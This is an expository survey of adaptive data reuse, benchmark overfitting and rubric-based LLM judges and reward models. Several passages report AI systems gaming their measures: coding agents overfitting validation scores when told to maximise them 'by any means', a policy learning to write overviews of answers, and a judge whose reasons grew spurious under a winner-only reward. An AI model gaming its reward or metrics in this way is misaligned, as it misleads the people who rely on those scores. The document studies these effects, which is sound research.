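On the random data, with a threshold of 0.04, Thresholdout's reported accuracy was off by up to four points, while the ordinary holdout's was off by 13. In another run, 20 attributes were slightly informative, and the analyst still found a good classifier. Dwork and colleagues used smaller settings than their proof requires, so the experiment shows the method can work outside its guarantee.

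The guarantees are often too weak to be useful at ordinary sample sizes. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020) found in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* that the worst-case bounds often fail to beat dividing the data and using a fresh portion for each question. In their own method, Guess and Check, the analyst uses any method to propose an answer and a margin of error, and the algorithm checks them against a holdout set. Each failed check widens the margins that later answers need, so the margins widen little for an analyst who rarely overfits.

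Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm suits cases where only the best result so far matters, as on a machine learning competition's leaderboard. The organiser chooses a step size, say one percentage point. If a new entry's error rate beats the best published rate by more than one step, the organiser publishes the new rate, rounded to a whole number of steps. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old rate. If the published best is 20%, an entry with a 19.4% error rate changes nothing, while one with 18.6% produces a new published best of 19%. Another version has no fixed step and requires a lead of at least one standard error of the difference between the two entries.

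Because the published rate can fall only a limited number of times, competitors learn little about the hidden labels. With a suitable step size, the error of the published best grows no faster than $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, whatever strategy competitors use. In a simulated boosting attack on 4,000 labels, ordinary scoring greatly exaggerated the attacker's accuracy, while the Ladder's bias was small. When Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 real entries to a Kaggle photo-rating competition, the ranking hardly changed.

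### Searching for a better guideline

The Open Rubric System of Jia and colleagues follows a general guideline on choosing and weighting criteria when it writes them for a pair of answers. Jia and colleagues improved this guideline in advance with an automated search, starting from a version written by an expert. In each round, a language model adds, deletes or modifies principles to produce 32 edited versions, eight from each of the four guidelines kept from the previous round. A larger model then uses each version to judge about 2,000 human-labelled pairs, and the search keeps the four most accurate versions. The model that proposes edits is also trained on those four, so it becomes more likely to suggest similar edits.

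This model receives only each version's overall accuracy, not the pairs, so it can't copy the features of a particular winning answer into the guideline or deliberately construct two guidelines that differ on one known pair. But the versions kept in every round depend on the same 2,000 labels, so this is still adaptive reuse. Jia and colleagues call these pairs a held-out set, which is true only in the sense that they don't overlap with the final evaluation benchmarks.

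Suppose the search runs for ten rounds and so tests 320 versions. The table shows the value of each growth rate at $k = 320$ and $n = 2{,}000$.

| Procedure | Growth of the error | Value |
|---|---|---|
| All versions fixed in advance | $\sqrt{\log k / n}$ | 0.05 |
| Each version depends on earlier exact scores | $\sqrt{k/n}$ | 0.40 |
| The same, with noise added to the scores | $k^{1/5}(\log k)^{3/5}/n^{2/5}$ | 0.43 |
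| Fresh pairs for each of $r = 10$ rounds | $\sqrt{r \log k / n}$ | 0.17 |
| The Ladder | $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ | 0.19 |

The rates leave out constants, so these values are not margins of error. For example, the boosting attack with 320 criteria exaggerated accuracy by 9 points rather than 40. Still, the values show how much larger the error can be when a search builds on its own results. They also show why Rogers and colleagues were disappointed with the theory, since added noise has no visible advantage at this scale.

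The search is probably far from the worst case. If each round influences the next only through which 4 of 32 versions survive, ten rounds pass on about 150 bits of information. The description-length bound from the previous section then gives a margin of 0.16, compared with 0.05 for 320 versions fixed in advance. The real margin should be somewhat wider than 0.16, because the scores also shape the training of the model that proposes the edits.

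Chance gains can build up over the rounds. Suppose no edit makes a real improvement, and each one changes the verdict on 200 of the 2,000 pairs, with every change as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one. If the 32 edits are independent, the best of them will still appear to gain about 1.5 points. The next round edits that version and tests the results on the same pairs, so their scores carry over the chance gain and can add to it. If each round used new pairs, the scores would not include chance gains from earlier rounds.

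The system also scored higher with the refined guideline than with the expert's original on other data. On RewardBench 2, which played no part in the search, it scored 90.7 with the refined guideline and 85.4 with the original, using the same judge and prompt. On the Chinese part of PPE Preference, another benchmark, it scored 82.3 and 74.6, respectively, although some of that gain may come from a separate guideline for that domain. Luck on the 2,000 pairs can't explain these gains, so the search must have found some principles that apply more widely.

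This doesn't tell us how much the accuracy on the 2,000 pairs was exaggerated. Measuring that would require new pairs from the same source. The model that scored the guidelines during the search was also the judge in this comparison, so some of the 5.3 points could come from wording that happens to suit that model, and might not carry over to another judge.

RewardBench 2 also stops being an independent test of the guideline once anyone uses its scores to choose the next version. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) warns that a holdout set becomes part of the search if researchers consult it repeatedly and revise their method in response.

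### Why reuse has often done little harm

Evidence from image recognition and data science competitions suggests that researchers can reuse a test set many times without overfitting much. By 2019, researchers had been testing image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for about a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

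The pattern of the drops doesn't fit overfitting. If researchers had been adapting their models to the old test images, the latest models should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less. The top ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, while AlexNet, a much earlier one, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The ranking hardly changed, and each point gained on the old ImageNet images corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of the images they had collected, accuracy almost returned to its original level.

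Kaggle provides a cleaner test, because it splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Competitors see their public scores throughout the contest, but their private scores decide the winner. In 2014 Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle as clear evidence that reuse leads to overfitting. In 2019 Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 Kaggle competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* and found little sign of overfitting. Even among the best entries, public scores typically exaggerated accuracy by less than one point. Most of the exceptions had very small test sets or a faulty split. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 10,000 test examples, five times as many as Jia and colleagues used in their search.

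One of these competitions received 35,247 entries and had 249,344 public test examples, so $\sqrt{k/n}$ is about 0.38. By the worst-case rate, it was almost as exposed as the imagined ten-round search, where the value is 0.40, yet its public and private scores agreed closely. The damage must therefore depend heavily on how people choose their next question, not just on the number of questions per example.

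Blum and Hardt suggest that people are in effect running the Ladder themselves if they use the test set only to check whether their latest entry is well above their previous best, and ignore smaller differences. Another possible explanation is that successful methods are simple enough to describe in a few words, which leaves little room to fit chance features of the test data.

### Have reward models overfitted their benchmarks?

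For reward models, which score answers during training, the evidence is less reassuring. RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for them, tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared 31 leading open models and found that improvements from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench did not consistently lead to better results on newer benchmarks. One model with 27 billion parameters scored 95.0 on RewardBench and averaged 67.0 on six other benchmarks, while one of their own models, with only 0.6 billion parameters, scored 85.2 and averaged 68.6.

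Adaptive reuse would produce this pattern, but so would differences between the benchmarks, and the new ones also test other skills. RewardBench also has flaws that could favour the wrong models without any reuse. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), GPT-4 decided which answers counted as correct for some RewardBench prompts, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. In *reWordBench* (2025), leading models lost much of their accuracy, often falling below chance, when inputs were altered in ways that should not have changed which answer was better. This shows that they rely on superficial features, but they could have learned to do so from their training data rather than from repeated testing.

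*RewardBench 2* (2025) comes closest to a controlled comparison. Its developers trained their own reward models and did not tune the new benchmark to them. Scores on the original RewardBench and the new benchmark were more closely related for these models than for outside teams' models. The developers read this as a possible sign that outside teams had been optimising for the original. However, models that one team trains in one setup may be alike in other ways, which could also make their scores more consistent.

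### When an algorithm does the searching

Kaggle competitors know that private data will decide the winner, so they have a reason to distrust a small lead on the public leaderboard. A search algorithm discounts a small lead only if its designers program it to do so. Jia and colleagues' search keeps the four best versions however small their lead, then trains a model to propose more like them.

An extreme case appears in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers. Its developers gave a coding agent the results of six models on 107 tasks and asked it to find a way to estimate a model's overall score from only 32 tasks. After each attempt, they gave the agent its validation error, calculated by leaving out one of the six models at a time. Over 34 methods, this error fell from 2.43 points to 0.01. On a seventh model, which the developers had withheld, the error rose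 from 3.90 to 4.00, so the apparent progress was entirely overfitting. However, six models are a tiny sample, and a search with 2,000 preference pairs should be much less prone to overfitting.

Larger experiments show that automated search can avoid this outcome. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had AI agents develop models for eight tasks, including training a reward model on 160,000 preference pairs. In one set of runs, the agents saw no validation scores and learned only whether each attempt had beaten the best so far, which is a stricter form of the Ladder. They did at least as well as agents that received full scores. For classification tasks with 5,000 validation examples, 50 attempts and up to seven improvements, the guaranteed margin of error was 2.4 points for the first attempt and 4.7 points for the seventh improvement.

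Bertran and colleagues also tested whether the agents' methods were simple. Another model condensed each method into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens (short pieces of text), and new agents without access to the validation data were largely able to reproduce the results from these prompts. But when the original agents had access to the validation data and were told to maximise the validation score by any means, that score was more than 10% better than the holdout result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. The short prompts did not reproduce those gains. The gap between validation and holdout results therefore depended more on the agents' instructions and access to the data than on the use of machines to search.

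Jia and colleagues' search has features of both cases. The model that proposes edits can't read the pairs, and a language model is likely to suggest sensible principles. But its only reward is accuracy on those pairs, and it sees the exact scores. A rubric search could give the model less information. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes a method for agents that repeatedly modify themselves and test each change on the same benchmark. The agent learns only whether a change passed, and the statistical test for each change accounts for every sequence of earlier decisions that could have led to that change.

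Requiring a minimum lead may not be enough. In the invented example, where every edit is worthless and changes 200 verdicts, the Ladder requires a lead of one standard error, or about 0.7 points. The best of 32 such edits would gain about 1.5 points by luck and pass. A search that tests many candidates at once therefore needs a wider margin, or new pairs to confirm the winner.

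## Do judges decide better when criteria are written with the answers in view?

Someone who writes a rubric from the prompt alone has to guess what will matter in the answers. Studies of human graders suggest that this is hard, and they are the best argument for reading the answers first, although a writer who does so may fit the criteria to accidental features of those answers.

### Standards that change during grading

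In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) observed nine industry practitioners building tests for a language model. In the standard task, the model picked out up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria, participants gave outputs a thumbs up or down, and the tool searched for automatic checks that agreed with their ratings.

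As they graded, five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria for kinds of bad output they hadn't expected, and also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Another participant noticed that the model sometimes wrote "#Nike" and sometimes just "Nike", and had to work out whether a ban on hashtags applied to the symbol or the company. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said.

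Most of the criteria did not depend on reading the outputs, however. Seven of the nine participants asked for suggestions before grading anything, and eight were pleased that the suggestions covered what they wanted. They typically deleted a few and added one or two of their own. Reading the outputs mainly helped them fill gaps and decide what the criteria meant.

Seeing outputs can also help with details that nobody could infer from a prompt. One participant said they would set a length limit by plotting the lengths of a batch of outputs and checking whether the unusually long ones rambled. A limit such as "is under 80 words" could then be based on many outputs instead of the difference in length between two answers.

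But a standard can also drift towards whatever the model produces. Two participants began by requiring every extracted entity to be a proper noun. After seeing how many outputs broke this rule, both wanted to require only that most entities were proper nouns. The original rule may have been too strict, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes. Shankar and colleagues describe such criteria as giving "a dependent, rather than independent assessment of quality", and they doubt that more time would have settled them. They did not measure whether the revised criteria were better. The study had only nine participants, in sessions of about an hour, so it can show that drift happens but not how common it is.

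Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, makes the stronger claim that even teachers who never made a mistake would give many pieces of student work different grades under analytic and holistic grading. He is writing about essays, designs and other work that has no single right answer. In analytic grading, the teacher judges the work on each criterion from a fixed list and combines the results, usually with a formula. In holistic grading, the teacher forms an overall judgement and then gives reasons for it. Sadler argues that the grades would differ because a fixed list often misses what is special about a particular work.

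This is a conceptual argument, not an experiment. It assumes each work has a true grade for both methods to approximate, and Sadler admits that this leaves open what a true grade could be. He also exempts tasks whose criteria cover everything that matters, such as devising a method to solve a technical problem, where the method only has to be effective, efficient and robust.

His argument only partly supports criteria written after seeing the answers. A system that reads the answers, writes weighted criteria and averages the marks may capture what is special about those answers, but it still reduces quality to a formula. In holistic grading, the teacher reaches a verdict first and then uses criteria to explain it, so the criteria can't correct a biased verdict.

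### Starting from the differences

The Open Rubric System turns looking first into a fixed procedure. Jia and colleagues give a judge the prompt, both answers and a general guideline on choosing criteria, but not the label. The judge then works through these steps:

1. It analyses the question and notes red lines, meaning facts, safety limits and explicit instructions that no answer may violate.
2. It lists between one and five decisive differences between the answers and rates the importance of each.
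3. It turns these into weighted criteria, drawing on the guideline.
4. It compares the answers on each criterion and gives a mark from −2 to 2, where a positive mark favours the first answer.

A program outside the judge then computes the average

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $v_k$ is the mark on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. There is one exception to the scale. If only one of the answers crosses a red line, the mark is 100 or −100, which in practice decides the comparison. The judge does all this twice, with the answers in both orders. If the two results disagree, the system records the pair as "Same".

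At the second step, the instructions tell the judge not to start by thinking about what a good answer looks like, which is what a prompt-only writer has to do. In the sky example, a judge given the correct short answer and the blueberry one would find that they differ little in length and not at all in their use of a comparison, so it would have to write about the physics. The correct short answer and the long wrong one differ in all three ways, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that the judge will give the physics the most weight.

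Jia and colleagues tested reduced versions of the system on RewardBench 2 and on the Chinese part of PPE Preference, with the same model as judge throughout. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Version | RewardBench 2 | PPE, Chinese part |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria written from the prompt only | 86.2 | 75.5 |
| Answers visible, no list of differences | 88.9 | 80.6 |
| Full system | 90.7 | 82.3 |

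The full system beats prompt-only criteria by 4.5 points and, on the Chinese part of PPE, by 6.8. Most of the gain comes from writing the criteria with the answers in view (2.7 of the 4.5 points and 5.1 of the 6.8), although Jia and colleagues emphasise the structured list of differences. The remaining 1.7 points on the Chinese part amount to roughly 20 of its about 1,200 pairs.

It is less clear that the criteria themselves improved. The prompt-only version writes its rubric in one stage and judges in another, whereas the full system, according to its published prompt, produces the differences, criteria and marks in a single reply. A judge that sees both answers while writing the criteria can come to favor one answer and choose criteria that support it. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may form such preferences and that they can't fully prevent it. Giving only the finished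 criteria and the answers to a separate judge would show how much of the gain comes from the criteria, but they report no such test.

The comparison may also depend on how ties were scored. The full system recorded 20.1% of the Chinese PPE pairs as "Same" and gave a clear verdict on the other 79.9%, yet its accuracy is 82.3%. Ties therefore apparently earned partial credit or were excluded. If they were excluded, a version could gain accuracy by giving contradictory verdicts on the hardest pairs. Jia and colleagues don't give the share of ties for the two reduced versions, so we can't check whether this affected the comparison.

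They also used the system as a reward. Three training runs started from the same in-house model, used the same data and differed only in the reward. One run used a conventional reward model, which gives each answer a single number. Another applied the guideline to one answer at a time, and the third used the full pairwise system.

| Reward | IFEval | IFScale | EQ-Bench | JudgeMark-v2 | Chinese SimpleQA | Average |
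|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional reward model | 82.3 | 54.8 | 82.2 | 43.8 | 78.9 | 68.4 |
| Guideline, one answer at a time | 82.7 | 56.2 | 81.6 | 49.4 | 77.2 | 69.4 |
| Full pairwise system | 83.0 | 59.0 | 81.2 | 54.4 | 79.1 | 71.3 |

The pairwise system has the best average, but nearly three quarters of its 2.9-point lead over the conventional model comes from JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model grades creative writing. On the other four tests, the average gain is about one point. The judge also never compared answers using criteria written from the prompt alone, so the training results support comparing answers in pairs but provide little evidence about when to write the criteria.

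### One checklist, written after reading other answers

A writer can learn from answers without writing new criteria for each pair. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had four models of different sizes answer each instruction, so that the answers varied in quality. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, read these answers and wrote a checklist of the ways an answer could fail, with a weight from 0 to 100 for each item. Viswanathan and colleagues then used this checklist, unchanged, to score other answers that they sampled separately. For comparison, the same model also wrote checklists from the instructions alone.

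Viswanathan and colleagues assessed both kinds of checklist on four qualities. A natural checklist follows from the instruction, an objective one is easy to verify, a comprehensive one covers most of what matters, and an atomic one checks one thing per item. The researchers graded the checklists for 50 instructions themselves, and GPT-4o graded those for all 500 instructions in the collection without being told which method had produced each checklist. The figures are percentages.

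| Grader | Checklist written from | Naturalness | Objectiveness | Comprehensiveness | Atomicity | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Instruction only | 94.9 | 88.5 | 74.0 | 68.0 | 38.0 |
| Authors | Instruction and sample answers | 93.9 | 91.9 | 82.0 | 90.0 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | Instruction only | 88.0 | 88.9 | 69.2 | 98.6 | 40.6 |
| GPT-4o | Instruction and sample answers | 85.1 | 89.7 | 64.8 | 99.0 | 51.2 |

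The authors and GPT-4o both preferred the checklists written after reading answers. The authors preferred them 28 to 19 in the 50 cases they graded, a margin that chance could easily produce. GPT-4o's preference, about 256 to 203, is more convincing.

The graders disagreed about comprehensiveness, which matters most here because the main reason to read answers is to find requirements that someone who saw only the prompt would miss. The authors rated the checklists as more comprehensive when they were written after reading answers, while GPT-4o rated them as less comprehensive. Both rated these checklists as slightly less natural. This would be expected if some items came from the sample answers and had no basis in the instruction, though the drop is too small to prove much.

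Viswanathan and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each kind of checklist. The model produced two answers per instruction, and the judge scored both against the checklist. The researchers used direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model, to train the model to favour the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

Training with checklists based on answers raised the average of the four IFEval scores from 77.3 to 78.6, while training with checklists based on instructions alone lowered it to 75.8. (The paper gives the last average as 76.9, but the four scores average 75.8.) On FollowBench, which adds constraints to an instruction one by one, the share of cases in which the model met every constraint rose from 71.4% to 75.3% with answer-based checklists and to 72.8% with instruction-only ones. On InFoBench, another test of detailed instructions, both kinds raised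 the score by about six points. Viswanathan and colleagues say that IFEval results varied moderately between their models, so a gap of two or three points there deserves some caution. Still, these results are better evidence for the criteria than the Open Rubric System's ablation, because the checklist writer never saw the answers that the judge scored and so could not have chosen items to favour one of them.

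Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, also argue for reading an answer before writing criteria, because criteria written from a prompt alone tend to be generic or fail to match what models actually write. When they gave the criteria writer a sample answer and a set of principles for good rubrics, the resulting policy scored 63.8 on HealthBench, up from 60.9, and 74.1 on LLMEval-Med, another medical test, up from 71.7. They added the answer and the principles together, so either could be responsible for the gains.

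A later stage of their method depends more directly on reading the answers. The writer studies two of the strongest answers and adds criteria for whatever makes them exceptional. For example, "is the code correct?" might become a requirement to handle a particular edge case efficiently. This stage raised the two scores from 65.0 to 66.2 and from 75.6 to 79.5. It also made the rubrics longer and harder, so a writer told to add demanding criteria without reading any answers might have achieved some of the same gain.

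### Good criteria from people who had not seen the answers

Prompt-only criteria may be weak partly because of who writes them. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 difficult pairs of answers from existing benchmarks and had experts write two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each pair. The experts saw only the instruction, not the two answers, because Zhang and colleagues wanted to keep the features of particular answers out of the criteria.

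They then tested the same judges with no rubric, with criteria each judge had written from the instruction, and with the experts' criteria. The table shows accuracy in per cent for four of the seven judges.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own criteria | Experts' criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

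Across all seven, the experts' criteria raised accuracy by 22 to 28 points over the judge's own. Neither the experts nor the judge had seen the answers, so seeing them can't explain the gap. The experts inferred more from the same instruction. For example, one user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The experts' rubric requires the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The judge's rubric checks the arithmetic based on an assumed rate, so it penalises an answer that asks for the rate and rewards one that makes it up.

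Reading the answers might have helped the model here, since one of them mentions the missing rate. It might also have led the model to favor the neat calculation in the other. The comparison doesn't include criteria that a model wrote with both answers in view, so we can't tell.

The size of the gap probably doesn't carry over to ordinary pairs. Zhang and colleagues selected instructions with unstated requirements, and pairs in which the worse answer was much longer, better formatted or more confident, so judges without a rubric often did worse than chance. The human criteria also received far more care. Two annotators worked independently on each rubric, and a senior reviewer merged their versions. During quality control, the team tried rubrics out on other model answers, so what models write informed the human criteria to some extent, but the people writing the criteria did not see the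 pair those criteria would decide.

Adding more model criteria written from the prompt alone did not close the gap. Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy stayed at about 57% however many rubrics it sampled, but it rose from 75.4% to 85.3% as Zhang and colleagues increased the number of human criteria from two to eight. The best of five rubric-generation methods recovered 53.8% of the human criteria. Depending on the method, 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched none of the experts' criteria, although a criterion can be reasonable without appearing on an expert's list.

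Even a carefully written rubric can fail to separate two answers. In one example, two answers about drinking enough water both satisfied every item on the experts' rubric. The judge still chose one because it "aligns more with healthy hydration practices", which was not among the criteria. Someone who had read both answers before writing the rubric could at least have looked for a relevant difference, or recorded that there wasn't one.

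### The price of a new standard for each pair

Writing criteria for every comparison takes a lot of computation. Jia and colleagues ran the judge on 128 graphics processors with 80 GB of memory each during training, and scoring took 45% of the time for each step, compared with 33% for generating the answers. The 149 steps took about five days. A prompt-only rubric or a fixed checklist has to be written only once per prompt, although a judge still has to apply it to every answer.

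To limit the number of comparisons, they pick one of the policy's answers to each prompt at random as an anchor and compare the rest with it. With 16 answers, this takes 15 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Each comparison runs in both orders, and the judge writes new criteria each time, so a single prompt can still require 30 rubrics.

These rubrics may also contradict one another. Consider three new answers, unrelated to the sky example, whose qualities we can rate from 1 to 5:

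| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Detail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 5 | 9 |

With fixed equal weights, all three answers tie. Suppose instead that the judge compares two answers at a time and picks the one that leads on the criterion where they differ most. A and B differ most in accuracy, where A leads by four points, so A wins. B and C differ most in clarity, and B wins. C and A differ most in detail, and C wins. Each answer beats one of the others and loses to the other, so there is no best answer.

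The judge doesn't have to ignore the smaller differences for this to happen. Say that it gives a lead of four points a mark of 2 and a lead of two points a mark of 1, with a weight of 3 for the largest difference and 1 for each of the others. A's score against B is then

$$\frac{3 \cdot 2 - 1 - 1}{3 + 1 + 1} = 0.8,$$

and by symmetry B gets 0.8 against C, and C gets 0.8 against A. In this example, any extra weight for the largest difference, however slight, produces the same circle. Weights that stay the same for every pair cannot produce it, because each answer then has one weighted total and the totals can be put in order. If accuracy always has a weight of 3, for instance, A comes first with 19, then C with 15 and B with 11.

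With a single anchor, the circle makes the rewards depend on the draw:

| Anchor | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| C | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Training makes C more likely and B less likely if A is the anchor, but makes A more likely and C less likely if B is the anchor, even though the answers are the same. GRPO makes this worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the largest difference had a weight of 1.1 instead of 3, the rewards would shrink to about 0.06 and −0.06, but the advantages would stay the same size.

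These errors can cancel out because the anchor is random. In the example, every answer's reward averages 0 over the three possible anchors, which is what equal weights would have given. But the errors cancel only if training returns to similar answers often enough, and until then they add noise to every update.

Even without a circle, the rewards are hard to compare. When B is the anchor, A's reward comes from a rubric that stresses accuracy and C's from one that stresses clarity, but the training algorithm treats the two numbers as if they were on the same scale. One could avoid this by writing a single set of criteria for all the answers to a prompt after reading several of them, as Viswanathan and colleagues do with their checklists.

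Jia and colleagues don't report how often real judges produce such circles, so their frequency is an open question. Their general guideline may keep the weights fairly stable from pair to pair. People may be inconsistent in the same way, giving most weight to whatever stands out between two options. A system that copied this inconsistency would predict people's choices well but would be awkward to use as a reward, because no answer in a circle beats all the others.

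### Fixed answers and a policy in training

RewardBench 2, PPE and RubricBench contain fixed answers from models that were not trained to satisfy these criteria, so accuracy on these benchmarks can't show what happens when a policy is trained against the criteria.

Viswanathan and colleagues trained a policy on pairs of answers that they had sampled and scored beforehand, so the policy got no feedback on new answers during training. Even so, in early experiments their models sometimes learned to write an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. To address this, they added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly and without padding. A list of faults drawn from ordinary sample answers is unlikely to include a fault that appears only after training.

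The policy that Jia and colleagues trained faced fresh criteria at every step, and the judge recorded its answers as "Same" more often than benchmark answers. It did so for about 30% of pairs at the start of training and about 45% by step 70, compared with 10.6% on RewardBench 2. Answers from one policy resemble each other, so a judge that has to name the decisive differences between them often has only small ones to choose from. The policy also writes both answers in every comparison, which gives it some influence over which differences the judge finds.

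## Do judges invent criteria to defend a choice already made?

Jia and colleagues admit that their judge may already favour one answer before it picks criteria. If a judge then picks criteria to suit that answer, the rubric explains the verdict but had no part in reaching it. Psychologists looked for this behaviour in people long before anyone looked for it in reward models.

### Choosing a police chief

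In 2005 the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen published experiments in which people assessed a man or a woman for a stereotypically male job, such as police chief. The evaluators favoured the man and treated whichever strength he had, toughness or communication skills, as more important to the job. They didn't describe him as tougher or better at communicating than a woman with the same record.

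Another of their experiments tested a remedy by having some evaluators commit to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender. The discrimination disappeared in that group.

The samples were small, and the main result has not held up. In *Creative destruction in science*, Tierney, Hardy and colleagues (2020) combined materials from the first of these experiments and from a 2007 follow-up in a study with much more statistical power. Uhlmann was one of the researchers, so the repeat was not fully independent. The applicant's gender had no overall effect on the criteria. Male evaluators slightly preferred the woman, by about 0.13 standard deviations, and female evaluators had no consistent preference. Of the 194 scientists who forecast the results, 184 had expected the men to discriminate against women.

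One result resembles the original finding in reverse. Evaluators who considered themselves especially objective shifted their criteria in favour of the woman. Perhaps people do bend criteria to fit a preference, and the preference has changed since 2005. But this was one of many effects the study examined. The men as a group also had a slight preference but showed no overall shift in criteria, although a preference that slight might produce a shift too small to detect.

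The repeat did not include the commitment experiment. The best evidence on commitment comes from a large study by Charles Ebersole (2019), which Tierney and colleagues reanalysed. Participants with views on whether home care or day care is better for children read about studies that used different methods and reached different conclusions. One method assigned children at random and the other matched similar children statistically. Participants tended to reject the method of a study that contradicted their beliefs, unless they had said in advance which method they considered more valid.

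The parents' beliefs affected how they judged the methods, but their wishes did not. Some parents thought home care was better but still used day care. They had reason to hope the science would prove them wrong, yet they too judged the methods by what they believed. This makes the finding more relevant to language models, because a judge's early expectation that an answer will win could have the same effect, even if the judge doesn't want that answer to win.

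Choosing criteria to fit an existing opinion can be reasonable. Someone with good grounds for a belief has some reason to doubt a method that contradicts it. For example, a judge with good evidence that the sky doesn't reflect the sea should doubt a rubric that favours an answer claiming it does. But this becomes a problem when a developer uses the rubric to check the judge's opinion, because that opinion has already shaped the rubric. Lipton had the same worry about theories fudged to fit the data.

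### Four steps to a rubric

Chen and colleagues believe that language models behave this way. They write that a model with both answers in view "often constructs criteria post-hoc simply to defend an intuitive preference". They don't measure how often, but they designed RightDiff to prevent it. RightDiff is a judge trained on examples that a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, produces in four separate steps:

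1. The model reads the prompt and both answers and lists up to six differences, including points in favour of each answer. For every difference it quotes up to 20 words from each answer and marks the difference as material or immaterial. It must not say which answer is better.
2. The model receives the prompt and the list, but not the answers. It turns the material differences into two to five hard rules and at most two looser principles. Every hard rule must cite a difference and quote the part of the prompt that requires it.
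3. The model gets the answers back and decides which one does better on each criterion. It can declare a tie but can't change the rubric.
4. The model weighs these results and picks a winner. Its instructions forbid it to write that the rubric "correctly identifies" the winner, because at this point it is supposed to be deciding, not checking its own work.

The model never receives the label. Chen and colleagues use it only afterwards, to discard examples with the wrong winner. They also discard examples whose quotations don't appear in the answers. Checking the winner against the label is again a consistency filter, so the label still affects which rubrics are kept.

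The second step hides less than it seems to. Six differences, with 20 words from each answer per difference, leave room for 120 words from each answer, which is enough to include the whole 50-word preferred sky answer. The list also describes what each answer does, so a model that reads "explains scattering" for one answer and "says the sky reflects the sea" for the other can tell which is better and write rules to match.

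In the sky example, the instructions for the first step would keep out "is under 80 words" even if the answers weren't hidden. The list would include the difference between 50 and 200 words, but the instructions say that length is immaterial unless the prompt asks for it, and that no rule may come from an immaterial difference. This is a sensible guard against a common bias, but it also decides in advance part of what the labels are supposed to reveal. If people had preferred A because it was short, the model would still have named the physics as the reason, picked A and passed the filter.

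The separation also applies only to the training examples. The trained judge reads both answers, then writes the differences, the criteria, the results and the verdict in a single reply. The criteria come before the verdict, but the judge may have favoured one answer before writing them.

### Rewarding only the right winner

After imitating 50,000 of these examples, the judge went through reinforcement learning on 5,000 harder pairs, which it had got right in two to six out of eight attempts. Chen and colleagues compared several rewards. The simplest is 1 for the right winner and 0 for the wrong one. The full method multiplies this by a score for the judge's reasons:

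$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{right winner}] \times \frac{1}{K}\sum_{(i,j)} s_{ij}.$$

$K$ is the number of reasons in a reference list, made up of the material differences and criteria that the larger model wrote for the same pair. Another model scores how well the judge's claim $i$ matches reference reason $j$, from 0 to 1. Suppose the reference list has four reasons, and the judge matches two fully and a third by half. The judge's reward is 2.5/4, or about 0.63, if it picked the right winner and zero if it didn't. Each claim can match only one reason, and claims beyond the first $K$ don't count, so the judge gains nothing from vague claims that fit everything or from very long lists.

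The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter version, in per cent. Spurious correctness is the share of correct verdicts whose reasons do not match the reference reasons.

| Training of the judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5 |
| Reward for the winner only | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6 |
| Rewards for winner and reasons added together | 85.1 | 74.0 | 10.2 |
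| Rewards multiplied, no limit on the number of claims | 85.8 | 75.2 | 6.8 |
| Full method | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1 |

Rewarding only the winner made the judge slightly more accurate on RewardBench and slightly less accurate on RM-Bench, where the worse answer often looks more polished. This would be expected if the judge had come to rely more on appearance. Changes of one or two points could also come from chance in training, but the near doubling of spurious correctness is harder to attribute to chance. Without the limit on claims, the judge listed 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3.

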